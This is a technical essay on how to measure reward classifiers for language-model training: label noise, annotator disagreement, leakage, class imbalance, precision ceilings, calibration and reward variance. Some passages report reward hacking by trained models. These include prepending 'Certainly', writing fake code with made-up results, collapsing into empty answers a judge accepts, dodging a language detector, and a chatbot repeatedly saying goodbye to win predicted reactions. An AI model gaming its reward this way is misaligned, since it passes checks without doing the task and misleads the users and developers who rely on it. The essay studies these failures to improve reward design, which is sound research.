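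Random labelling mistakes multiply the accuracy gap between two classifiers by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, but the better classifier still scores higher on average. With 10% of the labels wrong, a 5-point gap becomes 4 points, and detecting it takes at least 50% more examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small set of noisy labels is reliable enough for choosing between models, but their bound for 1,000 labels allows an error of 4.8 points, which is too large to separate close candidates.

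If more than half the labels are wrong, $1-2e$ is negative and the ranking reverses. For example, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences about a simulated robot hand with the task's known reward, and finds that they conflict in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. A classifier that predicted the known reward perfectly would score 40% on the first dataset and 45% on the second.

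### Mistakes that a classifier can learn

The formula for $m$ also fails if the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong about the same items. Hurried crowd workers may prefer long answers, for example, and a classifier that trains on their choices can pick up the same habit. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a correction for noise that varies from item to item. With two classes it amounts to

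$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\eta),$$

where $g(x)$ is the chance that the classifier is right about item $x$ and $\eta(x)$ is the chance that the label is wrong. The covariance is negative if the classifier tends to fail where the labels do, and then the measured accuracy goes up.

Suppose crowd workers' preference for longer responses makes 10% of the labels wrong. Classifier C has learned the same preference, so it repeats all of those mistakes, and it gets another 4% of items wrong. Its true accuracy is 86%, but it scores 96% against the crowd's labels. Classifier D is right 95% of the time, but its errors are independent of the crowd's, so it scores only 86%. C therefore scores ten points higher than D despite being less accurate, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

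Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such habits in the training data of four open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and the models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. Preferring lists isn't necessarily a mistake, and the human raters mostly preferred them too on these pairs. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

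Further training against these features brought the models closer to human judgement, cutting the average rate of disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their overall score on RewardBench, a public accuracy test for reward models, stayed about the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that RewardBench also favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 determined some of its labels.

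Systematic mistakes also occur outside preference data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets, and that most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the human-corrected labels less often. At the actual error rates, though, correcting the labels didn't change the models' overall ranking, so shared errors have to be fairly common before they reverse a comparison.

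### How often annotators agree

Researchers can't observe $e$ directly, so they usually start from how often annotators agree. If two people each make random mistakes at rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 80% then implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 13%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, reports about 80% agreement in a second, blind check of 5% of the pairs. That is only about 67 pairs, so the agreement figure itself has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

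Agreement on general chat is often worse. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, for individual annotations from two datasets. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Not counting slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

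Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and traced more than three quarters to matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, rather than to mistakes. One user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Neither choice is wrong, so the true accuracy $a$ isn't well defined. A majority vote still produces a label, but the label reflects the majority's taste.

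People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for similar or identical items that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency is not just random noise that more votes would fix. Excluding these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

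Estimates of label noise in a single dataset can differ widely. HH-RLHF contains about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on it contradicted 26% of its labels, and *RLTHF* (2025) reports 25% for another reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise at 39%, using software that flags labels a trained model rates as implausible. The same method gave 48% for SHP, another preference dataset, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer.

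These figures don't count human mistakes, because the model may be wrong instead of the label. When Northcutt and colleagues asked crowd workers to check labels that the same technique had flagged, only 51% turned out to be errors. Still, some evidence suggests that many of the disputed HH-RLHF labels are wrong. In *SEAL*, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. *RLTHF* reversed the disputed labels and found that a policy trained on the modified dataset improved more than one trained on the original.

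### Discarding the disputed items

A common remedy is to keep only the items on which annotators agree. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. *Learning Norms from Stories* filtered its transfer tests this way, and the public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out items with high disagreement.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the items that people agree about and 60% of the rest. It would score 90% on the 555 *Plotto* plots that passed the filter, but 78.5% on all 900. The drop would be larger for the science fiction events, where a stricter filter removed 44% of the items. A policy in training will produce disputed outputs as well as clear ones, and the classifier will reward or penalise them all, but the filtered figure does not measure how well it scores the disputed ones. The unfiltered figure has problems too, since a disputed item may have no correct label.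 A developer can at least report the share of items removed alongside the accuracy.

### Leakage from training to test

A held-out test assumes that the training data contains nothing like the test answers. *Leakage* is any overlap between the training and test sets that breaks this assumption. The same sentence may appear in both sets with small changes, comparisons in both may share a prompt, or one person may have written or labelled items in both.

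Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models stay accurate on text from unfamiliar crowd workers, using three datasets of questions and sentences that crowd workers had written. One was OpenBookQA, with 5,457 science questions from 84 workers. The researchers trained BERT with a random split, and again with all the questions by five chosen workers held back for the test. Across five such groups of workers, accuracy was always lower on the unfamiliar workers' questions, by 12 to 23 points. Each test set had only about 50 to 130 questions, but five large drops out of five are unlikely to be due to chance.

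Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar workers had simply written harder questions. They held back one prolific worker's examples at a time, then moved 10–30% of them into the training set while keeping that set the same size. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had been learning individual workers' habits. Accuracy barely changed on the third dataset, which has about 400,000 examples. This leakage may therefore be worst for small datasets. It may also be weaker in preference data, since a worker who only picks one of two answers gives the model fewer habits to learn than one who writes the text.

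Sentences from the same comic strip could appear in both the training and test sets. *Learning Norms from Stories* describes a half-and-half split but no rule for keeping a strip's sentences together. Two sentences from the same panel have the same label, so separating them would inflate the score. Separating a Goofus panel from its Gallant counterpart might lower it, because they show the same situation but have opposite labels. Keeping each strip in one set would avoid both effects.

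Overlap between training and test data can be hard to trace when the data is public. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong", which suggests a bad label. On the preference items with bad labels, one high-scoring reward model agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. A model that judged only the answers would be unlikely to agree with bad labels that often. The reward model's 40 million training pairs may have included test items, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel can't tell which from its choices alone.

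### When a classifier beats the human raters

If a classifier matches the labels more often than human raters do, as the comic-strip classifier did, it may be relying on a shortcut that people ignore. But its higher score could also have a harmless explanation, such as training on the dataset's own labels, which the comic strip's raters hadn't practised on.

A classifier can also match the labels more often than a person does when each label combines several people's judgments. Suppose each person is wrong at random 11% of the time and the label is a majority vote of three, which cuts the label's error rate to about 3.5%. A fourth person would match the label 86% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 93% would match it 90% of the time, because it is more accurate than the fourth person.

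A score above $1-e$ is more suspicious than one above the raters' own score. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier whose predictions depend only on quality can't exceed 90% except by luck. A score of 96% on a large test set would mean either that the classifier is predicting the mistakes, through a shared bias or leakage, or that the estimate of $e$ is too high. This check doesn't work for the comic strip because its labels come from the characters, so there is no crowd disagreement from which to estimate $e$.

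Relabelling part of the test set can show whether wrong labels are distorting the accuracy figure, but only if the developer picks the right items. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked RewardBench using 50 items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students judged each item, and their majority verdict matched the label 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the models, not the labels, were wrong on those items. But the check couldn't have revealed a bias that the models share with the labels, because answers that reflect a shared bias count as correct. To find one, the developer would need to relabel a random sample that includes items the classifier appears to get right.

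## How does class balance distort the figure?

Accuracy can be misleading, even on a large and correctly labelled test set, if one class is much bigger than the other. The *Plotto* results in *Learning Norms from Stories* are an example. A DPCNN, one of the older neural networks, reached 74.8% accuracy after training on the comic strip and then on some of the plots. BERT reached 74.1% after training on the strip alone. The same table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesses unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect ones. The DPCNN scored 0.10 and BERT scored 0.34.

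The published figures fit a test set of 278 events, with 71 in the smaller class (probably the normative one) and the following counts.

| | DPCNN | BERT | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the smaller class | 1 of 71 | 38 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Correct on the larger class | 207 of 207 | 168 of 207 | 207 of 207 |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 by convention |

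The DPCNN put 277 of the 278 events in the larger class. BERT found more than half of the smaller class but classified one fewer event correctly overall than a program that ignores the text. The paper also reports seemingly high precision (81.2%) and recall (74.8%) for the DPCNN, but both match averages weighted by class size, so the larger class dominates them.

### Measuring the two kinds of error

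The *true positive rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of good outputs that a classifier accepts. The *false positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are good. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the classifier's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad ones. If $t$ is the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $g$ the base rate, meaning the share of good outputs in the set, then

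$$\text{accuracy} = gt + (1-g)(1-f), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)f}.$$

The Matthews correlation uses the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the Matthews correlation because it is high only if the classifier does well on all four counts. But it still depends on the share of positives in the test set. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, give an invented example in which a classifier does worse on both classes in a second test set, yet its accuracy and Matthews correlation both rise because the share of positives is 60% instead of 90%. Balanced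 accuracy correctly falls, because it equals the accuracy on a test set with equal classes. The Matthews correlation is therefore a fair way to compare two models on the same *Plotto* events, but not to compare results from different test sets. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), mistakes in the reference labels make the Matthews correlation even harder to interpret.

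### One classifier at three base rates

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the share of good outputs, but some other scores, such as precision, change with that share.

| Share of good outputs | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Precision | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
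| 5% | 90% | 95% | 32% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 8% | 0.26 |

If 5% of outputs are good, 1,000 outputs include 50 good ones and 950 bad ones. The classifier accepts 45 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, so only 45 of the 140 outputs it accepts are good.

A program that rejects everything is right 95% of the time on the same outputs, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick it. But it is useless as a reward because it gives every output the same score, which makes every advantage zero and leaves the policy nothing to learn from. A classifier can also have high accuracy and reward only bad outputs. If it rejects all the good outputs and accepts 5% of the bad ones, it is 90% accurate at this base rate.

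Low base rates also affect which outputs are rewarded in each training step. If the policy samples eight outputs per prompt and 1% of its outputs are good, each group of eight has an 8% chance of containing at least one good output and a 57% chance of containing at least one bad output that the 90% classifier accepts.

### What optimisation does with a yes-or-no reward

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

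$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential equals 1 for a rejected output and $w = e^{1/\beta}$ for an accepted one. So the ideal policy multiplies the odds of producing an accepted output by $w$, and leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs as they were.

In the 5% example, the starting policy produces accepted good, rejected good, accepted bad and rejected bad outputs in the ratio 45 : 5 : 95 : 855. Optimisation multiplies the two accepted groups by $w$, so the share of good outputs becomes

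$$\frac{45w + 5}{140w + 860}.$$

With $w = 10$ ($\beta$ of about 0.43), the good share is 20%. As the penalty weakens and $w$ grows, the share approaches an upper limit of 45/140, or 32%, which is the classifier's precision on the starting policy's outputs. This limit would be 90% if half the starting outputs were good, and 8% if only 1% were. Best-of-n sampling has the same limit, and its good share is 29% with $n = 16$.

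A classifier with 32% precision is quite useful at first, since it can raise the share of good outputs more than sixfold. Once that share reaches 32%, the policy receives the full reward on every output, although 68% of them are bad, so further training on the same reward can't raise the share of good outputs.

The classifier's accuracy on the policy's own outputs falls during training, although the classifier itself doesn't change. At $w = 10$, training has made the bad outputs that the classifier accepts ten times as likely relative to the bad outputs it rejects. The classifier therefore accepts 53% of the policy's bad outputs, up from 10%, and its accuracy is 58%.

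Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the corresponding formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which replaces $w$ with a factor of at least $w^2$. It still treats all accepted outputs alike, so the ceiling stays the same. Mroueh also proves that, unless the starting success rate is 0 or 1, every point at which the process can settle has a higher success rate than the starting policy. Success here means a reward of 1, so it includes false positives. Under the formula, a policy that never succeeds on a prompt at the start will never succeed on it later.

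### Why training can end below the ceiling

In real training, the mix of accepted outputs changes. As in the five-output example, the more probable of two accepted outputs is reinforced more, so its lead grows. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified version of GRPO that, among correct outputs, the one with the highest starting probability eventually dominates. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so if the classifier always accepts the same outputs, the same argument applies to those outputs, whether or not they are good.

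Suppose the most common accepted output in the 5% example is a bad stock reply with a probability of 2%, while the good outputs are all different and have a probability of 0.1% each. The stock reply comes to dominate the outputs, and the good share falls towards zero instead of reaching 32%.

Language models can also learn a feature that many false positives share. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using an answer-checking program designed to make mistakes. When the program accepted any output containing "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with a correct checker. When the word was "python", they wrote something like computer code and made up its result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of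 58 studies, gives the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with correct rewards.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start and whether it tends to accompany right answers. The number of false positives didn't determine the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a small range around the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers halved this range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side, either too high or too low, the starting false positive rate fell but the models ended up worse. The one-sided reward had probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

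Errors that weren't introduced deliberately can do similar damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers that the judge accepted. But a policy doesn't exploit every false positive. In another study they cover, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps.

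### False positives against false negatives

In the 5% example, halving the false positive rate from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling from 32% to 49%, while halving the false negative rate (the share of good outputs that the classifier rejects) raises it only to 33%. On a balanced test set, either change would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, so a developer couldn't tell from accuracy alone which error rate had fallen.

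This calculation assumes that the classifier always labels the same output the same way. If its errors were random each time, no bad output could reliably earn a reward, and there would be no precision ceiling. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning would then depend on Youden's index, $J = t - f$. The policy's accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. In the running example $J$ is 0.8, so a policy trained for long enough without a KL penalty could approach 100% good outputs. With the penalty, it would level off below 100%.

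One experiment tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping verdicts at random. The model solved about 13% of the 594 validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with correct rewards. When the rewards had a $J$ of 0.3, it solved 16.0% if all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% if all were false positives. The gap is about eight problems, averaged over five runs, which is only modest evidence that false positives do more harm.

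GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may explain part of the gap. When 70% of correct programs go unrewarded and no wrong ones are rewarded, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small, so each reward counts for more. By Rad and colleagues' formula, learning should initially be 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The difference would be smaller in practice, because they sampled only eight programs per problem.

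A trained classifier usually gives the same text the same score, so its errors are more like the mistakes Egashira and colleagues planted than like random ones. In their experiments, repeated false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both recovered much of their accuracy at arithmetic, but their answers would not satisfy a user who wanted normal English. False negatives can also lower the final result. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

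The two kinds of error also matter when choosing between real classifiers. Gupta and Joshi list true and false positive rates for a language model that judged mathematics answers ($t$ = 83.8%, $f$ = 33.6%) and for a reward model tested on different data ($t$ = 60.8%, $f$ = 2.0%). Their balanced accuracies are close, at 75% and 79%. But if those rates held for a policy whose outputs were good 5% of the time, the judge's precision would be 12% and the reward model's 62%.

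Researchers disagree about which measure to maximise. Gupta and Joshi contrast Rad and colleagues' case for $J$ with advice to put precision first, which they attribute to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Its revised version says the paper's experiments can't establish a general preference. One problem is that swapping the false positive and false negative rates also changes overall accuracy unless the classes are balanced. For a classifier with fixed errors and a low base rate, the ceiling calculation favours precision. But precision alone isn't enough, since a classifier that accepts only one good output in a million, and no bad ones, has perfect precision but almost never gives a reward.

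### A reward built on one reaction in a thousand

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Meta used as a reward for its chatbot. The classifier was trained to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Users did so for about 0.1% of messages, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training set of a million examples.

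Accuracy would have meant little here, because always predicting "no reaction" is right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues instead reported an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 held-out conversations. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. At the natural rate, 5,000 messages would include about five Love reactions, so they probably enriched the test set with positive examples too.

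They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, and tried two weights for the Love reward. They compared the resulting models with a baseline in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
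| Change in actual Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

So a reward learned from very rare events produced more of them. The classifier predicted increases of 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the actual increases, and the 95% interval for the smaller actual increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The chatbot also learned a shortcut. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user had shown no sign of wanting to leave. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

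### Reweighting and resampling

Meta's enriched training set is an example of *resampling*, which changes how often each class appears. *Reweighting* makes each rare example count for more in the loss. If 5% of examples are good, giving them 19 times the weight of bad ones makes the two classes count equally, so the classifier can no longer do well in training by rejecting everything.

Both methods shift the classifier's scores. Raising the positive share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a positive by 111, and a classifier trained on the enriched data learns the higher odds. The baseline chatbot's average Love score of 0.022 was about 22 times the real reaction rate. The shift affects training if the reward is a probability or a yes-or-no decision, but not if it is the log-odds, because then the shift only adds a constant to every score.

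With a yes-or-no reward, balancing the classes can even lower the ceiling, because it makes the classifier accept more outputs. Suppose the classifier accepts 60% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones before balancing, and 90% and 10% afterwards. Balanced accuracy rises from 79% to 90%. If only 5% of outputs are good, however, precision falls from 61% to 32%, which lowers the ceiling.

Neither method adds information about the rare class. A set of 500 labels with a 5% base rate contains 25 good outputs, and copying each of them 19 times still leaves only 25 distinct examples. A true positive rate of 90% estimated from those 25 would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

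A balanced test set has the same weakness if its developer reports precision without adjusting it for the base rate. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, advises checking that the base rate in a study matches that of the population where doctors will use the classifier. For a reward classifier, that population is the policy's own outputs. A developer can measure $t$ and $f$ on a balanced set and put the policy's base rate into the precision formula, but small errors in $f$ then change the result a lot. If a classifier accepts 10 of 100 bad test outputs, the Wilson interval for its false positive rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. At a 5% base rate and with $t$ at 90%, its precision could be anywhere from 21% to 46%.

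Wrong labels do more harm when good outputs are rare. If 5% of outputs are good and annotators mislabel 2% of all outputs at random, 28% of the outputs labelled "good" are bad. Reweighting the rare class would give these mistakes the same extra weight as the correctly labelled examples.

The adjustment also assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay the same on the policy's outputs. In the 5% example, $f$ rose from 10% to 53% by the time the good share reached 20%. Changing the proportions of the original data can't correct for that, because the false positives that the policy favours may be rare or missing in that data. The developer would have to collect outputs from the policy and label them.

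## Why do calibration and the spread of scores matter?

Training depends on the size of each score, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The four scores average 9, so the useful answer gets a negative advantage and training makes the policy less likely to produce it. If the long answer had scored 10 instead, the ranking of the four answers and the accuracy on pairs would have been the same. But the average would have been 6.5, and training would have made the useful answer more likely.

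### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are good. To check this, researchers sort outputs into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with its share of good outputs. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

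$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - g_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs, an average prediction of $\bar p_b$ and a share $g_b$ of good outputs. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs.

| Predicted probability | Outputs | Good outputs | Share good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
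| 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.10, and accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 77.5%. If the developer replaces each prediction with the observed share (0.10, 0.35, 0.60 or 0.80), the ECE falls to zero. Accuracy stays at 77.5%, because no output crosses the cut-off.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. A classifier that gives every output 0.505, the overall share of good outputs, also has an ECE of zero, but a model can't learn from a constant reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore relies more on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, where lower is better. In the example, the original classifier scores 0.174, the recalibrated one 0.162 and the constant one 0.25.

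Models trained on comparisons need a different calibration check, because only the gap between two scores is meaningful. *WildReward* (2026) converts the gap into a confidence, $\sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + b)$, fits $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark and measures the ECE on the other half. Treating a single Bradley–Terry score as a log-odds can give very inaccurate probabilities. When Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with a widely used reward model, the predicted probability was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

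### Probability, log-probability or logit

A classifier's *logit* is its unbounded score before the logistic function is applied. A developer can use the logit $z$, the probability $p = \sigma(z)$, or the log-probability $\log p$ as the reward. All three rank outputs identically, but the gaps between scores are very different.

| Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | −8.0003 |
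| −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

The logit reward separates outputs with logits of 4 and 8 by 4 points, while the probability reward separates them by less than 0.02. To compare the two fairly, suppose the developer sets the KL penalty for each so that the ideal policy favours an output at 4 over one at −4 by a factor of about 3,000. The ideal policy then favours the output at 8 over the one at 4 by a factor of 55 under the logit reward, but only 1.16 under the probability reward.

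If each output is either good or bad and the classifier is calibrated, this near-tie is correct, because an output with a logit of 8 is only 1.8 percentage points more likely to be good than one with a logit of 4. The logit reward rises by the same amount for that gain as for a move from 0 to 4, which increases the probability of a good output by 48 points. It also has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its reward by making the classifier more certain.

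*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a bounded reward for models trained on comparisons. The method subtracts the score of a reference output from the score of the policy's output, applies the logistic function, and averages the result over several references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the chance that a judge would prefer the policy's output to a reference. The reward changes fastest when the policy's output and the reference are equally good, and levels off as the policy's output becomes better than the reference.

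A bounded reward gives the policy little guidance once most of its outputs score near the top. GRPO partly hides this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If it sampled only two outputs, and the classifier gave them probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards were the corresponding logits of 4 and 8. This would be true even if the small difference were noise.

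Log-probability behaves like the logit for bad outputs and like the probability for good ones. With $\log p$ as the reward and a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $p$ and rescales. If $p$ is the true chance that the output is good, the result is the same distribution as sampling from the starting policy and keeping only good outputs. This is Bayes' rule, and Agnihotri and Kapoor cite the connection as a reason to want calibrated rewards, although they use $p$ itself as the reward.

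### Which overconfidence can tuning fix?

Some classifiers are overconfident by a constant factor, so that all their logits are, say, twice as large as they should be. Dividing every logit by a constant $c$ corrects this. It leaves accuracy unchanged, because every logit keeps its sign and its rank. If the logit is the reward, the quantity that training maximises becomes

$$\frac{z}{c} - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{c}\left(z - c\beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

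Dividing the logits by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by $c$, apart from an overall factor that can be offset by changing the learning rate. A developer who tries several penalties and keeps the best one may therefore correct uniform overconfidence without measuring it. If the reward is a probability, the division also changes the relative spacing of rewards. For example, logits of 4 and 8 give nearly equal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997, but dividing the logits by 4 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88.

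Dividing every logit by the same constant can't fix overconfidence that affects only some outputs. Suppose a classifier's logits are twice too large on familiar outputs, so that 88% of the familiar outputs with a logit of 4 are good. The classifier also gives a logit of 6 to outputs in a style missing from its training data, and only half of those are good. Dividing by 2 gives the familiar outputs the correct probability of 0.88, but it gives the unfamiliar ones 0.95. The unfamiliar outputs still receive the higher reward whatever positive constant the developer chooses.

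Agnihotri and Kapoor found this kind of uneven error in a language model that judged whether answers were correct. They calibrated its scores with a scale and a shift, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers that other models gave to mathematics problems. After calibration, the judge slightly underestimated how often the policy was right on problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average prediction was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Before calibration, answers that it scored above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on a general-knowledge test but only 74% on programming tasks.

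### Why low variance slows learning

Razin and colleagues study the spread of rewards directly. Their *reward variance* for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a large difference between two outputs that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing. In the five-output example, the perfectly accurate classifier with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 had 1/2,500 of the variance of the true labels.

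Their main theorem sets a minimum on how long training takes. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time needed to raise the average of some reward by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward used for training, and it holds whatever the reward model's accuracy.

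The proof starts with the size of the first update. Each push in the five-output table was a probability times an advantage, so if all likely outputs earn nearly the average reward, every push is tiny. Later updates could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore stays small for a long time.

They then construct two reward models for the same policy. The first ranks every output correctly but keeps all the rewards within a range of width $1/T$, and training with it takes time that grows at least in proportion to $T$. The second gives a reward of 1 to one excellent output and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order, with rewards close to zero. Training with it quickly raises true quality, provided the excellent output isn't too rare at the start. With 1,000 possible outputs, the second model would rank at most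 0.2% of pairs correctly.

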